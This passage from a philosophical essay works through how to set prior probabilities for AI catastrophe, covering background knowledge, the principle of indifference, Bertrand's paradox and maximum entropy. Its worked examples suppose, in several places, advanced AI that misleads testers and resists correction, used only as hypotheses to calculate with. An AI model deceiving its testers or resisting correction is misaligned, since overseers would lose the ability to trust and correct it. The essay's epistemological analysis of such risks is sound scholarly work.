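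Meacham's case makes permissivism look plausible, at least for priors, but neither permissivism nor the view that only one prior is rational gives us a number. As Meacham says, calling the right function uniquely rational doesn't identify it. Permissivists, meanwhile, can reject some numbers. The rational credences in a hypothesis might run only from 0.45 to 0.5, as in one of Climenhaga's examples. So a forecaster who prefers 1/100 to 1/10,000 needs a reason on either view, and if she has none, she may do better to report a range.

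### Which facts go into the background

Someone who says "it will probably rain tomorrow" usually means that rain is probable given evidence such as the forecast and the falling air pressure. Peden explains that, for Keynes, the speaker has left these premises unstated. People who quote "priors" for AI catastrophe likewise tend to assume that human beings exist, that they have computers, and that companies are trying to build more capable AI.

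Let C be AI catastrophe, k the background that someone takes for granted, and e the evidence she considers separately. Bayes' theorem then says:

P(C | k and e) = P(C | k) × P(e | C and k) / P(e | k)

The number people call the prior is P(C | k), which depends on the facts they include in k. Suppose, for illustration, that what a well-informed person knew in 1900 leaves 10,000 equally probable histories of the world up to 2100. AI catastrophe happens in 25 of the 10,000. In 740 of the 10,000, by 2026 people have built AI that can do skilled work, and 20 of those 740 end in catastrophe. In 100 of the 740, testers have also caught such an AI misleading them by 2026, and 10 of those 100 end in catastrophe.

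| Background k | Evidence e | "Prior" P(C given k) | Bayes factor | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge in 1900 | Skilled AI exists, and testers have caught it misleading them | 0.25% | about 44 | 10% |
| Knowledge in 1900, and skilled AI exists | Testers have caught it misleading them | 2.7% | 4 | 10% |
| All of the above | Nothing further | 10% | 1 | 10% |

Three people could quote priors of 0.25%, 2.7% and 10% and still agree about everything, because moving a fact from the evidence e to the background k changes what they call the prior but not the posterior. Franklin thinks differences in background can usually explain disagreements about priors in real cases. An easy way to check this for a particular dispute about AI is to ask both people to list what they have put into k.

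### Counting a fact twice, or not at all

The posterior stays the same only if each fact counts once. Suppose a forecaster takes her prior of 10% from experts who already knew that testers had caught an AI misleading them. If she then treats that discovery as new evidence and multiplies the odds by 4, they rise from 1:9 to 4:9, or 31%. If she also counts the existence of skilled AI again and multiplies by 44 instead, she reaches 83%. The right answer is still 10%, because conditioning again on a fact already in the background should change nothing.

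Ernest could make the opposite mistake and not count the ball at all. He might give the white ball a probability of 1, because he already knows about it, and combine this with a prior of 1/2 for each urn, set without considering the ball. He would then stay at 1/2 instead of moving to the correct 2/3. Counting the ball twice would take him to 4/5. A forecaster can avoid both errors by choosing a cut-off date, putting everything known by then into k, and treating only later discoveries as evidence.

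She should also be careful about borrowing a Bayes factor from someone with different background knowledge. Franklin's example is the hypothesis that all humans are less than 5 metres tall, which every person observed so far supports. If an expedition found someone 4.99 metres tall, that person would also fit the hypothesis, but the hypothesis would then be almost certainly false, because we know that height varies continuously and that there is probably someone slightly taller. Similarly, an incident in which AI nearly causes a disaster is one more occasion without a disaster, but someone who knows how narrowly it was avoided may reasonably become more worried.

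### A prior on no evidence

Setting aside *all* evidence would mean setting aside even the knowledge that computers exist. Franklin says that a defender of logical probability would refuse to assign a probability to "this bird is red" given only a tautology, a statement true by logic alone. At most, the defender could say that words like "bird" and "red" label categories, so we should expect only a minority of things to fall into each. The same reasoning might give "AI catastrophe" a low probability, but it wouldn't give a specific number.

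The difficulty is clearer if we write the probability out. Let T₁, T₂ and so on be complete theories of the world, exactly one of which is true. They differ about the laws of nature, whether there is life, whether anyone builds computers, and everything else. Then

P(C) = P(T₁) × P(C | T₁) + P(T₂) × P(C | T₂) + …

Many of these theories include no human beings, so they contribute nothing to P(C). Judging P(C) directly would mean weighing all of them against the rest, and nobody has an intuition about that. If 1% "feels right" as the intrinsic probability of AI catastrophe, the feeling almost certainly comes from imagining a world that already has people and computers.

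We also can't get a neutral P(C) by being neutral about its parts. Peden calls a version of this the Problem of the Priors. Someone who gives each of ten independent coin tosses a probability of 1/2 of landing heads must be more than 99.9% confident that at least one will. If there were ten independent routes to AI catastrophe and each had a probability of 1/2, the probability of catastrophe would also be more than 99.9% before we considered any evidence.

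Much of what makes P(C) hard to judge cancels out when we condition on k. Suppose the probability of a world with our background facts is 10⁻³⁰, and the probability of such a world with an AI catastrophe is 10⁻³². Then P(C | k) is 1%. If the figures were 10⁻³⁰⁰ and 10⁻³⁰², it would still be 1%. Forecasters therefore don't need to agree about how surprising it is that people and computers exist.

They do need to agree about the relative weights of the theories that fit k. Suppose there are only two. Under the first, highly capable AI systems tend to resist correction, and the probability of catastrophe is 40%. Under the second, they don't, and the probability is 1%. If the theories have equal weight, P(C | k) is 20.5%. If the first has a weight of 1/100, P(C | k) is about 1.4%. If both theories predict the background facts equally well, the ratio of their weights has to come from the distribution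 on no evidence, as it did with green and grue.

Further evidence bears on catastrophe through these theories. Climenhaga argues that Bayes' theorem is useful when the hypothesis helps to explain the evidence, because we can then see how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence. A catastrophe in 2080 can't explain what testers find in 2026, but a tendency to resist correction can. Suppose the testers' findings are four times as probable on the theory that AI systems resist correction, and bear on catastrophe in no other way. The forecaster who began at 20.5% moves to about 32%, and the one who began at 1.4% moves to about 2.5%, so their estimates still differ by more than a factor of ten.

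## Dividing the possibilities and giving each an equal share

Suppose a forecaster can't decide between two theories about AI, one on which highly capable systems tend to resist correction and one on which they don't. She might give each a probability of 1/2. She would then be applying the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when the evidence doesn't favor any of them over the others. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, traces the idea to Laplace and notes that it has no rigorous formulation in ordinary probability theory, where it is only a heuristic.

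The philosopher Roger White (2010) gives a precise version in terms of *evidential symmetry*. Two propositions p and q are evidentially symmetric for a person, written p ≈ q, if her evidence supports neither more than the other. The principle is then:

If p ≈ q, then P(p) = P(q).

Huemer (2009) gives a short argument for the principle in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*. Suppose the probability of a proposition measures how much reason someone has to believe it. If she has no more reason to believe p than q, and no more reason to believe q than p, she must have equal reason to believe both. Huemer thinks this is nearly true by definition, although it assumes that we can treat the amount of reason as a quantity.

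White's version doesn't specify which propositions are symmetric. *Indifference to Anti-Humean Chances* contrasts it with a stronger principle that Richard Pettigrew has defended, under which a person with no evidence should give equal credence to every possibility she recognizes. The stronger principle always yields a number, but that number depends on which possibilities she recognizes.

### Four starting probabilities for AI catastrophe

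Here are four ways to apply equal shares to AI catastrophe, and the probability each gives after updating on evidence with a Bayes factor of 10.

| Division of the possibilities | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe; no catastrophe | 1/2 | 91% |
| No advanced AI; advanced AI without catastrophe; catastrophe | 1/3 | 83% |
| Six steps that must all occur, each with probability 1/2 given the earlier ones | 1/64 | 14% |
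| Six independent ways to fail, each with probability 1/2 and each sufficient for catastrophe | 63/64 | 99.8% |

The six steps might be that people build highly capable AI, deploy it widely, give it goals that conflict with ours, fail to notice, lose control of it, and never regain control. Someone who splits one of these steps in two gets 1/128 instead of 1/64, and someone who merges two of them gets 1/32.

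The last two rows both treat the 64 combinations of yes and no as equally likely. In the third row only the combination of six yeses is a catastrophe, while in the fourth every combination except six noes is. Which row a forecaster uses can depend on how she describes the problem. She will get a small probability if she thinks of catastrophe as requiring a long chain of events, and a large one if she thinks of safety as requiring six precautions to all work.

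A sensible forecaster would object that she has evidence about the steps and wouldn't give each one a probability of 1/2. That is a good reason to reject all four numbers, but her own number would come from the evidence, not from indifference.

### White's defense

Critics usually conclude from such examples that the principle of indifference is inconsistent. White replies that the judgments of symmetry were already inconsistent before anyone applied the principle. His example is a square of unknown size, but the argument works just as well for AI. Let C be catastrophe, N be no advanced AI, and S be advanced AI without catastrophe.

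1. The two-way division assumes that C ≈ not-C.
2. The three-way division assumes that N ≈ C and that S ≈ C.
3. If N ≈ C and C ≈ not-C, then N ≈ not-C.
4. But not-C is the same as "N or S". So the evidence supports "N or S" no more than it supports N alone.

This can't be right if the evidence supports S at all, and by step 2 it supports S as much as it supports C. The argument doesn't use equal probabilities, so even someone who rejects the principle of indifference has to give up one of the judgments of symmetry. Once she does, the principle no longer yields both 1/2 and 1/3.

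The weak point is step 3, which assumes that evidential symmetry carries over from one pair to the next. Evidence can support neither of two propositions more than the other without supporting both equally, because it can fail to settle how they compare, and then the symmetry need not carry over. If the evidence for C and not-C were exactly balanced, any small further sign of danger would make it favor C. Yet someone who has no idea whether there will be a catastrophe will often still have no idea after reading about one more worrying safety test. Her evidence is too thin or too mixed for a comparison, and it isn't obvious why she should then give C a probability of exactly 1/2. Meacham also argues in *Impermissive Bayesianism* that White's defense fails.

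Even if White is right, his defense makes the principle harder to use. Before applying it, a forecaster has to show that two propositions about AI are symmetric on her evidence, and having no opinion about them doesn't show that.

### Caution and accuracy

Pettigrew argues for equal shares from the idea that credences are better the closer they are to the truth, without relying on judgments of symmetry. One measure of inaccuracy is the Brier score, which squares the difference between each credence and the proposition's truth value (1 if true, 0 if false) and adds up the results.

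Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.1 in catastrophe and 0.9 in no catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, her inaccuracy is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02. If there is a catastrophe, her inaccuracy is 0.9² + 0.9², or 1.62. With a credence of 1/2 in each, her inaccuracy is 0.5 either way, which is the lowest possible worst-case inaccuracy. Pettigrew (2022), in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*, summarizes the general argument that a person's credences are irrational if some alternative has a lower worst-case inaccuracy, and that only equal credences have no such alternative.

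But the worst case depends on which possibilities are listed. With N, S and C as the possibilities, a forecaster who gives C a credence of 1/2 and the others 1/4 each has a worst-case Brier score of 1.75, counting combinations such as "N or C". Giving each 1/3 lowers that score to 1.33. So a cautious person must give catastrophe 1/2 if they list two possibilities and 1/3 if they list three.

It is also unclear why everyone should be so cautious. In a blog post, *Taking risks and picking posteriors*, Pettigrew uses a more general rule that lets people weight the best case, the worst case and those in between according to their attitude to risk. With two possibilities and the Brier score, someone who puts 90% of the weight on the best case may start with a credence in catastrophe of either 0.1 or 0.9, but not 1/2. Her attitude to risk doesn't determine which to choose.

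Myrvold's *Learning is a Risky Business* (2017) raises a different objection, that equal credences of the kind Pettigrew recommends make it impossible to learn from experience. Pettigrew later weakened his position, holding in *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022) that rationality permits the uniform prior but doesn't require it.

### Carnap's two measures

A small example from Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic illustrates Myrvold's point. It has two individuals and one property, F. Here the individuals are two AI models, and F is behaving well after deployment.

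A *state description* specifies which individuals have F, and there are four. A *structure description* specifies only how many have it, and there are three: both, exactly one, or neither. Equal weight on the structure descriptions gives each 1/3, and the two state descriptions in which exactly one individual has F share that structure's 1/3.

| First model | Second model | Equal weight on states | Equal weight on structures |
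|---|---|---|---|
| F | F | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| F | not F | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| not F | F | 1/4 | 1/6 |
| not F | not F | 1/4 | 1/3 |

On both measures, the probability that each model behaves well is 1/2. Suppose we learn that the first behaved well. With equal weight on states, the probability that the second will too is (1/4)/(1/2), which is still 1/2. With equal weight on structures, it is (1/3)/(1/2), or 2/3. The choice of partition therefore determines how a person updates on evidence as well as her starting probabilities.

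The gap grows with more evidence. Huemer shows that after n successes and no failures, equal weight on sequences of outcomes leaves the probability of another success at 1/2, while equal weight on proportions raises it to (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 98 well-behaved models, the two forecasters would be at 50% and 99% for the next one. Carnap at first recommended the measure that puts equal weight on structures, but according to Huemer, he later withdrew his support for the learning rule it produces.

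The six steps to catastrophe have the same ambiguity if we treat them as six yes-or-no conditions. Equal weight on the 64 combinations gives a 1/64 probability that all six hold. Equal weight on the *number* of conditions that hold, from none to six, gives 1/7. If we then learn that the first five hold, the probability rises to 1/2 under the first weighting and 6/7 under the second.

Structure descriptions are attractive because they allow learning. Schwarz, in *An alternative model of permissivism about epistemic risk*, argues that rational priors must favor some possibilities over others, including the possibility that observed patterns continue. This seems right, and the example of green and grue illustrates the same point. But someone who chooses a partition because she already thinks patterns continue is relying on a judgment of plausibility that indifference does not supply. That judgment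 also doesn't help much with the six conditions, since it is unclear whether they are similar enough for some to be evidence about the others.

### Keynes's indivisible alternatives

Keynes accepted the principle of indifference but restricted it to alternatives that we can't divide further in a relevant way. Roughly, the principle doesn't apply to a pair of alternatives if we know that one of them splits into alternatives of the same form as the original pair.

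If we know only that someone is holding a playing card, we shouldn't give "the three of clubs" and "some other card" 1/2 each, because "some other card" covers 51 alternatives, each as specific as the three of clubs. In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Smithson similarly restricts equal shares to the most specific hypotheses at a given level of explanation, or to groups that contain equally many of them. That permits 1/52 for each card and 1/4 for each suit.

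Keynes's rule doesn't support the simplest prior for AI catastrophe, 1/2, because "no catastrophe" splits into "no advanced AI" and "advanced AI without catastrophe". It doesn't support giving each of the resulting three possibilities 1/3 either, because catastrophe splits into extinction and permanent disempowerment, and advanced AI without catastrophe splits into futures in which people ban it, control it or live alongside it.

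We can stop dividing a deck at 52 cards because no finer division matters, but the future has no such stopping point. Someone could divide catastrophe by year, from 2027 to 2100, and keep "no catastrophe by the end of 2100" as a single alternative. Equal shares would then make the probability of catastrophe 74/75. Keynes's rule blocks this too, since we can divide "no catastrophe" just as finely, for example by who governs the world in 2100. But the rule doesn't determine which fine division to use instead, so it gives neither a probability for AI catastrophe nor a bound on it.

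### Huemer's explanatorily basic level

Huemer proposes that we apply indifference at the most basic level of explanation, giving equal probabilities to causes rather than to their effects. In one of his examples, someone draws a marble that may be red, blue or green, and makes sure a lamp is on if the marble is red and off otherwise. Because the marble's color determines the state of the lamp, we give each color a probability of 1/3. The probability that the lamp is on is therefore 1/3, rather than the 1/2 we would get by treating on and off as equally likely.

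His rule also covers cases where one fact holds in virtue of another. Suppose scientists put an artificial brain into one of 4 million physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. The probability that the brain is in pain is 2.5%, not the 1/3 it would be if pain, pleasure and neutrality each got an equal share.

These answers are convincing, and Huemer uses the same idea to defend learning from experience. If a process has some objective chance of producing a given outcome, that chance helps to explain the outcomes. If we spread probability evenly over the possible chances, then after one success the probability of another is 2/3, the same as when structure descriptions get equal weight. But this defense depends on what laws of nature are. Huemer accepts that if laws merely summarize what happens, as David Lewis thought, particular events are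 more basic. Sequences of events then get equal weight, and the probability of another success stays at 1/2.

Smithson objects that the defense also assumes the chance is stable. On a rival hypothesis, the chance of success is stable up to now and zero from now on. As with green and grue, no run of successes can favor one hypothesis over the other. So if they start with equal weight, the probability of another success is only about 1/2 even after a very long run.

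Huemer's rule, like Keynes's, doesn't give us a starting probability for AI catastrophe. Catastrophe is an effect, like the lamp being on, so we shouldn't start by giving it a probability of 1/2. We should look at its causes, such as the goals that training produces, the precautions that companies take and the laws that governments pass. But each of these has causes too. In the lamp and brain examples, Huemer stipulates what the basic alternatives are and which lead to the result. Nobody can list the basic alternatives for AI, or count how many lead to catastrophe.

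Huemer recognizes that we often don't know the most basic level. He suggests using the most basic level we know of and, when we discover a deeper one, revising our probabilities as if we had known about it all along. This is reasonable advice, but it makes the starting probability depend on how far AI research happens to have progressed.

When people disagree about which levels of explanation exist, Huemer suggests applying indifference to the competing theories instead. Smithson replies that theories can also be divided in more than one way. For example, we can give deterministic laws, probabilistic laws and laws that merely summarize events a probability of 1/3 each. Or we can first divide laws into those that merely summarize events and those that don't, and give each group 1/2. Both divisions are at the same level of explanation, so Huemer's rule gives no reason to prefer either.

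The forecaster with two theories about correction has this problem. When she gave them equal weight, the probability of catastrophe was 20.5%, the average of 40% and 1%. But AI systems might not resist correction, either because they have no lasting goals or because their lasting goals include accepting correction. If she counts these as separate theories, each with a 1% probability of catastrophe, and gives all three theories equal weight, her starting probability falls to 14%.

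## Checking the result for Bertrand's paradox

The four starting probabilities for AI catastrophe differed because each came from dividing the future into a different finite list and giving every item an equal share. Spreading probability evenly can also give conflicting answers when the unknown is a quantity, such as a length or a risk, because there is more than one scale on which to spread it. The best-known example is a question about a random chord of a circle, which the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published in the 1880s. It shows how to check whether such a prior stays the same when the problem is described differently.

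### The random chord

A chord is a straight line joining two points on a circle. An equilateral triangle drawn inside a circle of radius 1, with its corners on the circle, has sides of length √3. If someone picks a chord of this circle at random, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of the triangle? The principle of indifference seems to give three answers.

- **By direction.** Fix one end of the chord at a corner of the triangle and make every direction equally likely. The possible directions cover 180 degrees. The chord is longer than a side when it runs between the two sides that meet at that corner, which are 60 degrees apart. The probability is 60/180, or 1/3.
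- **By distance.** Fix the direction of the chord and make every distance from the center equally likely, from 0 to 1. A chord at distance d has a length of 2√(1 − d²), which is more than √3 when d is less than 1/2. The probability is 1/2.
- **By midpoint.** Make the chord's midpoint equally likely to fall in any two equal areas of the circle. The chord is longer than a side when its midpoint is less than 1/2 from the center. The circle of radius 1/2 has a quarter of the total area, so the probability is 1/4.

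Bertrand's paradox does not depend on the infinite number of chords, which Bertrand blamed when he concluded that the question was ill-posed. In *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox*, Churchill and Williams (2026) choose chords from finite sets in which every chord is equally likely, and they still get 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 as limits.

Bertrand's question also has many more than three answers. Swanson takes the principle of indifference to require only that the distribution of chords stay the same when we rotate the circle, and proves that this is consistent with any answer from 0 to 1. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi (2014), in *Solving the hard problem of Bertrand's paradox*, get any value p by spreading a probability of p evenly over the distances below 1/2 and the remaining 1 − p evenly over the larger distances.

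### The cube factory

In his chapter *Indifference* (1989), Bas van Fraassen gives an example with cubes instead of chords. A factory makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 cm. What is the probability that a cube's edge is at most 1 cm?

| Quantity | Range | Cubes with an edge of at most 1 cm | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of edge | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
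| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes. If lengths are spread evenly, half the cubes fall in the lowest eighth of the volume range, so volumes are not spread evenly. Someone who knows nothing else about the factory has no more reason to use length than volume.

### The same check on a risk

To check a prior for this problem, re-express the unknown quantity, apply the same procedure again, and see whether the answer moves.

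Suppose a forecaster thinks AI catastrophe has some objective chance, which depends on how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. She is sure only that the chance is between one in a million and one in ten. Her own probability for catastrophe should be the mean of the possible chances, weighted by how probable she finds each. She could spread her probability evenly over the chance itself, over its order of magnitude, or over the number N when she writes the chance as "one in N".

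| Even spread over | Probability that the chance is above 1% | Median chance | Mean chance (her prior) | Posterior after a Bayes factor of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chance | 90% | 5% | 5% | 34% |
| Its order of magnitude | 20% | 0.03% | 0.9% | 8% |
| N in "one in N" | 0.009% | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The mean in the middle row is (0.1 − 0.000001) divided by the natural logarithm of 100,000, which is about 0.1/11.5, or 0.9%. This mean is the prior for catastrophe. It is much larger than the median, 0.03%, because chances between 1% and 10% have only a fifth of the weight but contribute nine-tenths of the mean. Two people with this distribution could therefore appear to disagree if one quoted the mean and the other quoted the median.

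The result also depends on the limits of the range. If she lowers the bottom to one in a billion, an even spread over the chance still gives 5%, but an even spread over orders of magnitude now has a mean of 0.5% and a median of 0.001%. The spread over orders of magnitude can't extend down to zero, because the range would then contain infinitely many of them.

Failing the check shows that her choice of scale, not ignorance alone, determined her number, so she needs a reason for that choice. It doesn't show that 5% is wrong. "5%" and "one in twenty" mean the same thing, and if she had evidence that the chance was probably above 1%, she could express that evidence on any of the three scales without changing her prior. The second column may help her find a reason for her scale, since she may have an opinion about whether the chance is above 1% even if she has none about scales.

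### Whether logarithms solve the problem

Many people would choose the order of magnitude. Van Fraassen sets out an argument for this when a quantity can't be negative and its unit is arbitrary. A cube's length is the same whether we measure it in centimeters or inches, so we might want to give ranges such as 1 to 2 and 10 to 20 the same probability. Only an even spread over the logarithm does this.

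The rule gives the same answer for the cubes whether we use edge lengths or areas. If the edge is between 1 and 3 cm, the probability that it is less than 2 cm is log 2/log 3, or 0.63. If the area of a face is between 1 and 9 cm², the probability that it is less than 4 cm² is log 4/log 9, which is also 0.63. Taking reciprocals doesn't change the result either, so the forecaster gets the same prior whether she uses the logarithm of the chance or of N.

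But van Fraassen shows, following Peter Milne, that the rule gives conflicting answers for a mixture. Suppose a glass holds 10 cc of wine and water, with at least 1 cc of each. The probability that at least half of the mixture is water is 0.27 if we spread probability evenly over the logarithm of water's share of the total, but 0.5 if we spread it evenly over the logarithm of the ratio of wine to water.

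The chances of catastrophe and of avoiding it add up to 1, like the shares of water and wine in the mixture. In the forecaster's example, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is between 90% and 99.9999%. If she spreads her probability evenly over the logarithm of that chance, her prior for catastrophe is 5.1%. If she uses the logarithm of the chance of catastrophe instead, it is 0.9%. So even someone who always uses logarithms has to decide whether to apply them to the chance of catastrophe or to the chance of avoiding it.

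### Jaynes's straws

The physicist E. T. Jaynes thought Bertrand's question had a single answer. In *The Well-Posed Problem* (1973), he imagines tossing long straws onto a circle drawn on the floor. The question doesn't specify which way the observer is facing, how big the circle is or exactly where it lies. Jaynes argues that if there is a definite answer, it can't depend on any of these.

1. *Rotation.* The direction the observer faces makes no difference, so the probability of a chord can depend only on how far its midpoint is from the center.
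2. *Scale.* A straw that crosses a small circle also crosses any larger circle with the same center. If the answer is the same for both circles, the probability that the midpoint is within a distance r of the center of a circle of radius R must be (r/R)^q, for some positive number q. A chord is longer than the triangle's side when r is less than R/2, so the answer is (1/2)^q. The distance method has q = 1 and the midpoint method has q = 2. The direction method does not fit the formula for any q.
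3. *Translation.* A straw can also cross two circles that lie slightly apart, and its midpoint is in a different place relative to each. The same set of straws must have the same probability whichever circle we use to calculate it. That is true only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, then tossed broom straws onto a 5-inch circle. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely fitted Jaynes's distribution. He attributes the fit to the throwers' lack of skill. Any other distribution would differ from one circle to the next, and people who can't reliably hit a circle can't consistently produce such differences.

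This explains what happens to straws well, but *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (Drory, 2015) argues that the symmetries don't favor 1/2. In step 3, moving the circle leaves the straw where it was, which makes sense only if we select a chord by throwing a straw. Drory derives all three of Bertrand's answers from rotation, scale and translation by imagining different ways of selecting the chord. He also reports a simple experiment that supports an answer other than Jaynes's. I find Drory's argument convincing because Bertrand never mentions straws.

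Jaynes was unsure how widely his method applied. He could not see how to apply the method to the wine and water problem, and suggested that it leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy every symmetry.

### One question or several

In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Nicholas Shackel argues that there are only two ways to resolve the paradox. One is the *distinction strategy*, which is to treat Bertrand's question as several questions, each with its own answer. The other is the *well-posing strategy*, which is to treat it as one question and try to show that the principle of indifference gives it one answer. Jaynes follows the well-posing strategy.

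Louis Marinoff's *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox* (1994) is the main example of the distinction strategy. It holds that the question is vague and that clearly stated versions have consistent answers. Van Fraassen objects that the principle of indifference was supposed to turn an incomplete problem into a definite one. If someone has to tell us which quantity to spread probability evenly over, we no longer need the principle to choose it. Shackel adds that Bertrand asks about random choice in general. Not knowing how someone will select the chord is more of the ignorance that the principle is meant to handle.

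The distinction strategy helps the forecaster even less. We can ask someone who poses the chord question whether they mean a stick or a pair of pebbles, but the forecaster has only one question, whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and her three scales don't correspond to different things she might have meant by it.

Some critics try to rule out particular answers. Shackel rejects 1/4 because all the diameters of a circle have the same midpoint, so the midpoint method gives them a total probability of zero. Drory replies that we can exclude diameters from the question and still get 1/4. In *Bertrand's paradox revisited*, Rowbottom (2013) rejects all three methods because none considers every possible cut through the circle, but thinks this makes the paradox harder to solve.

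Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, interpret the paradox differently, as a proof that *labelling invariance* fails. This is roughly the requirement that an even distribution remain even when we rename the possibilities. They argue that renaming changes which distribution looks even, but doesn't change the probabilities. If half of the cubes have edges of at most 1 cm, for example, then half have volumes of at most 1 cm³. So Gyenis and Rédei think that the principle of indifference survives the paradox, but they also argue that no version of it can guarantee accurate predictions. A forecaster who accepts this can move between her scales without contradiction, but still doesn't know which one to start from.

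Shackel offers his own solution in a 2024 book with the same title as his paper. He proposes that a more general principle about evidence limits when indifference applies. This fits Bertrand's view that the chord question has no answer.

### Averaging over every way of choosing

If no way of choosing a chord is better than the others, perhaps we should average over all of them. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi do this after separating two problems. The "easy" problem is to say what someone is throwing, and the "hard" problem is to say what "at random" means once we know that.

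For a stick, they describe a way of throwing by a probability distribution over the stick's position across the circle, from 0 at one edge to 2 at the other. They divide this range into equal cells and consider every distribution that is even over some of the cells and zero on the rest. With four cells there are 15 such distributions. A long chord requires a position in one of the two middle cells, and the 15 distributions give this the following probabilities:

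| Probability of a long chord | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of distributions | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The average is 1/2. Aerts and Sassoli de Bianchi let the number of cells go to infinity and call the result the *universal average*. The universal average is 1/2 for a stick, 1/3 for two pebbles that land on the circumference, and 1/4 for one pebble that lands inside the circle and marks the chord's midpoint.

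Shackel's book has a chapter on this proposal. Among other objections, he asks why the cells should be equal and why each distribution should take only two values. He also argues that there are infinitely many ways to weight the distributions, so the paradox recurs in the choice of weighting. Averaging over the weightings would require weighting those as well, and so on.

Sassoli de Bianchi replied in *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, dated 31 October 2026. It is a preprint, and he discloses that he used Claude and ChatGPT to prepare it, but the main proofs are short enough to check by hand. He proves that all *indifferent* weightings give the same average. A weighting is indifferent if it doesn't change when we cut the range into equal cells and rearrange them. Such a weighting must give cells of the same length the same average probability, so the average distribution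 is even. We don't have to choose between indifferent weightings, so there is no regress.

His second theorem concerns the choice of distributions. If a distribution is even within each of n equal cells, averaging it over all n! rearrangements of the cells gives an exactly even distribution. For example, suppose four cells have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Each number appears in each cell in six of the 24 possible orders, so every cell averages 1/4. The distributions can therefore take any number of values, and no limit is needed. Distributions that are not rearrangements of each other can also have different weights.

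A companion paper, *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), adds that if an indifferent weighting never selects a distribution that puts positive probability on a single exact position, it can select only the even distribution. So an average over different ways of throwing must include some that put positive probability on exact positions.

All this answers Shackel's worry about the regress, but only for someone who already knows which cells are equal. Sassoli de Bianchi concedes that averaging can't supply that knowledge, and proves it. Suppose a distribution on the range from 0 to 2 stayed the same both when we rearranged equal cells and when we stretched or shrank parts of the range. The rearrangements would require it to be even, so the probability between 0 and 1 would be 1/2. If we then shrink the part from 0 to 1 to fit between 0 and 1/2, and stretch the rest to fill the gap,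 the probability between 0 and 1/2 becomes 1/2. But in an even distribution it is 1/4, so no such distribution exists.

The universal average therefore can't help the forecaster choose between 5% and 0.9%. The average is 5% if she divides her range of chances into cells of equal width, and 0.9% if each cell covers the same fraction of an order of magnitude. Both calculations are indifferent between cells of equal size, but they measure size differently.

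She might average the answers instead. Shackel considers giving Bertrand's three answers equal weight, which yields 13/36, and Sassoli de Bianchi replies that this answers a different question, in which someone first chooses at random what to throw. If the forecaster averages 5% and 0.9%, she gets about 2.9%. Including the 0.001% from the "one in N" scale lowers this to about 2%, so she would have to decide which scales to include.

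### What could supply the scale for AI catastrophe

Sassoli de Bianchi gets the scale for a thrown stick from geometry. Apart from a constant factor, only one measure of sets of lines in a plane stays the same when we slide or rotate the plane. We have reason to use that measure because the thrower can't control where the stick lands. To get a scale for AI catastrophe this way, we would need a change that clearly leaves the problem the same, as sliding the floor does for the stick.

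Time is perhaps the best candidate. Suppose that an AI catastrophe will happen eventually, and that the forecaster has no idea whether it will take years or millennia. She might give equal weight to a wait of 1 to 10 years, 10 to 100 years, and so on. These weights can't add up to 1 unless she sets a shortest and a longest wait. With limits of 1 year and 10,000 years, the probability of catastrophe in the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100 is 47%. Raising the upper limit to a million years lowers the probability to 31%.

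Besides choosing the limits, she would have to ignore much of what she knows. AI has changed a great deal within a few decades, which gives her reason to treat the next 50 years differently from 50 years in the distant future. By contrast, moving the circle across the floor gives us no reason to change the probabilities we assign to the straw.

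## Choosing the distribution with maximum entropy

A forecaster who knows something about the probabilities themselves may be unable to assign equal shares. If she knows that the chance of AI catastrophe is at most 1/6, for example, she can't give catastrophe and its absence 1/2 each. For such cases, Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what she knows. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes 1968) presents this as a step towards removing arbitrariness from priors.

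### Entropy and the loaded die

The *entropy* of a distribution measures how uncertain it leaves someone about which possibility is true. For possibilities with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, it is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, think this is a reasonable measure of uncertainty. It is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely, for instance, and adding an impossible one doesn't change it. So if someone knows nothing but the list of possibilities, Jaynes's rule gives each an equal share, as the principle of indifference does.

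In Jaynes's best-known example, a die has averaged 4.5 over many tosses, where a fair die would average 3.5, and the problem is to assign each face a probability for the next toss. Many distributions have a mean of 4.5. One gives faces 4 and 5 a probability of 1/2 each, but its entropy is only 1 bit, and it gives the other faces zero probability although nothing we know rules them out.

Taking a tiny amount of probability from face 1 and the same amount from face 3, and giving both to face 2, leaves the mean unchanged. This raises the entropy if p₁ × p₃ is greater than p₂², and the reverse change raises it if p₁ × p₃ is smaller. In the distribution with the highest entropy, the two must therefore be equal, so p₂/p₁ = p₃/p₂. The same holds for any three consecutive faces, so each face is more probable than the one before by a constant factor, which is about 1.449 for a mean of 4.5.

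| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5.4% | 7.9% | 11.4% | 16.5% | 24.0% | 34.7% |

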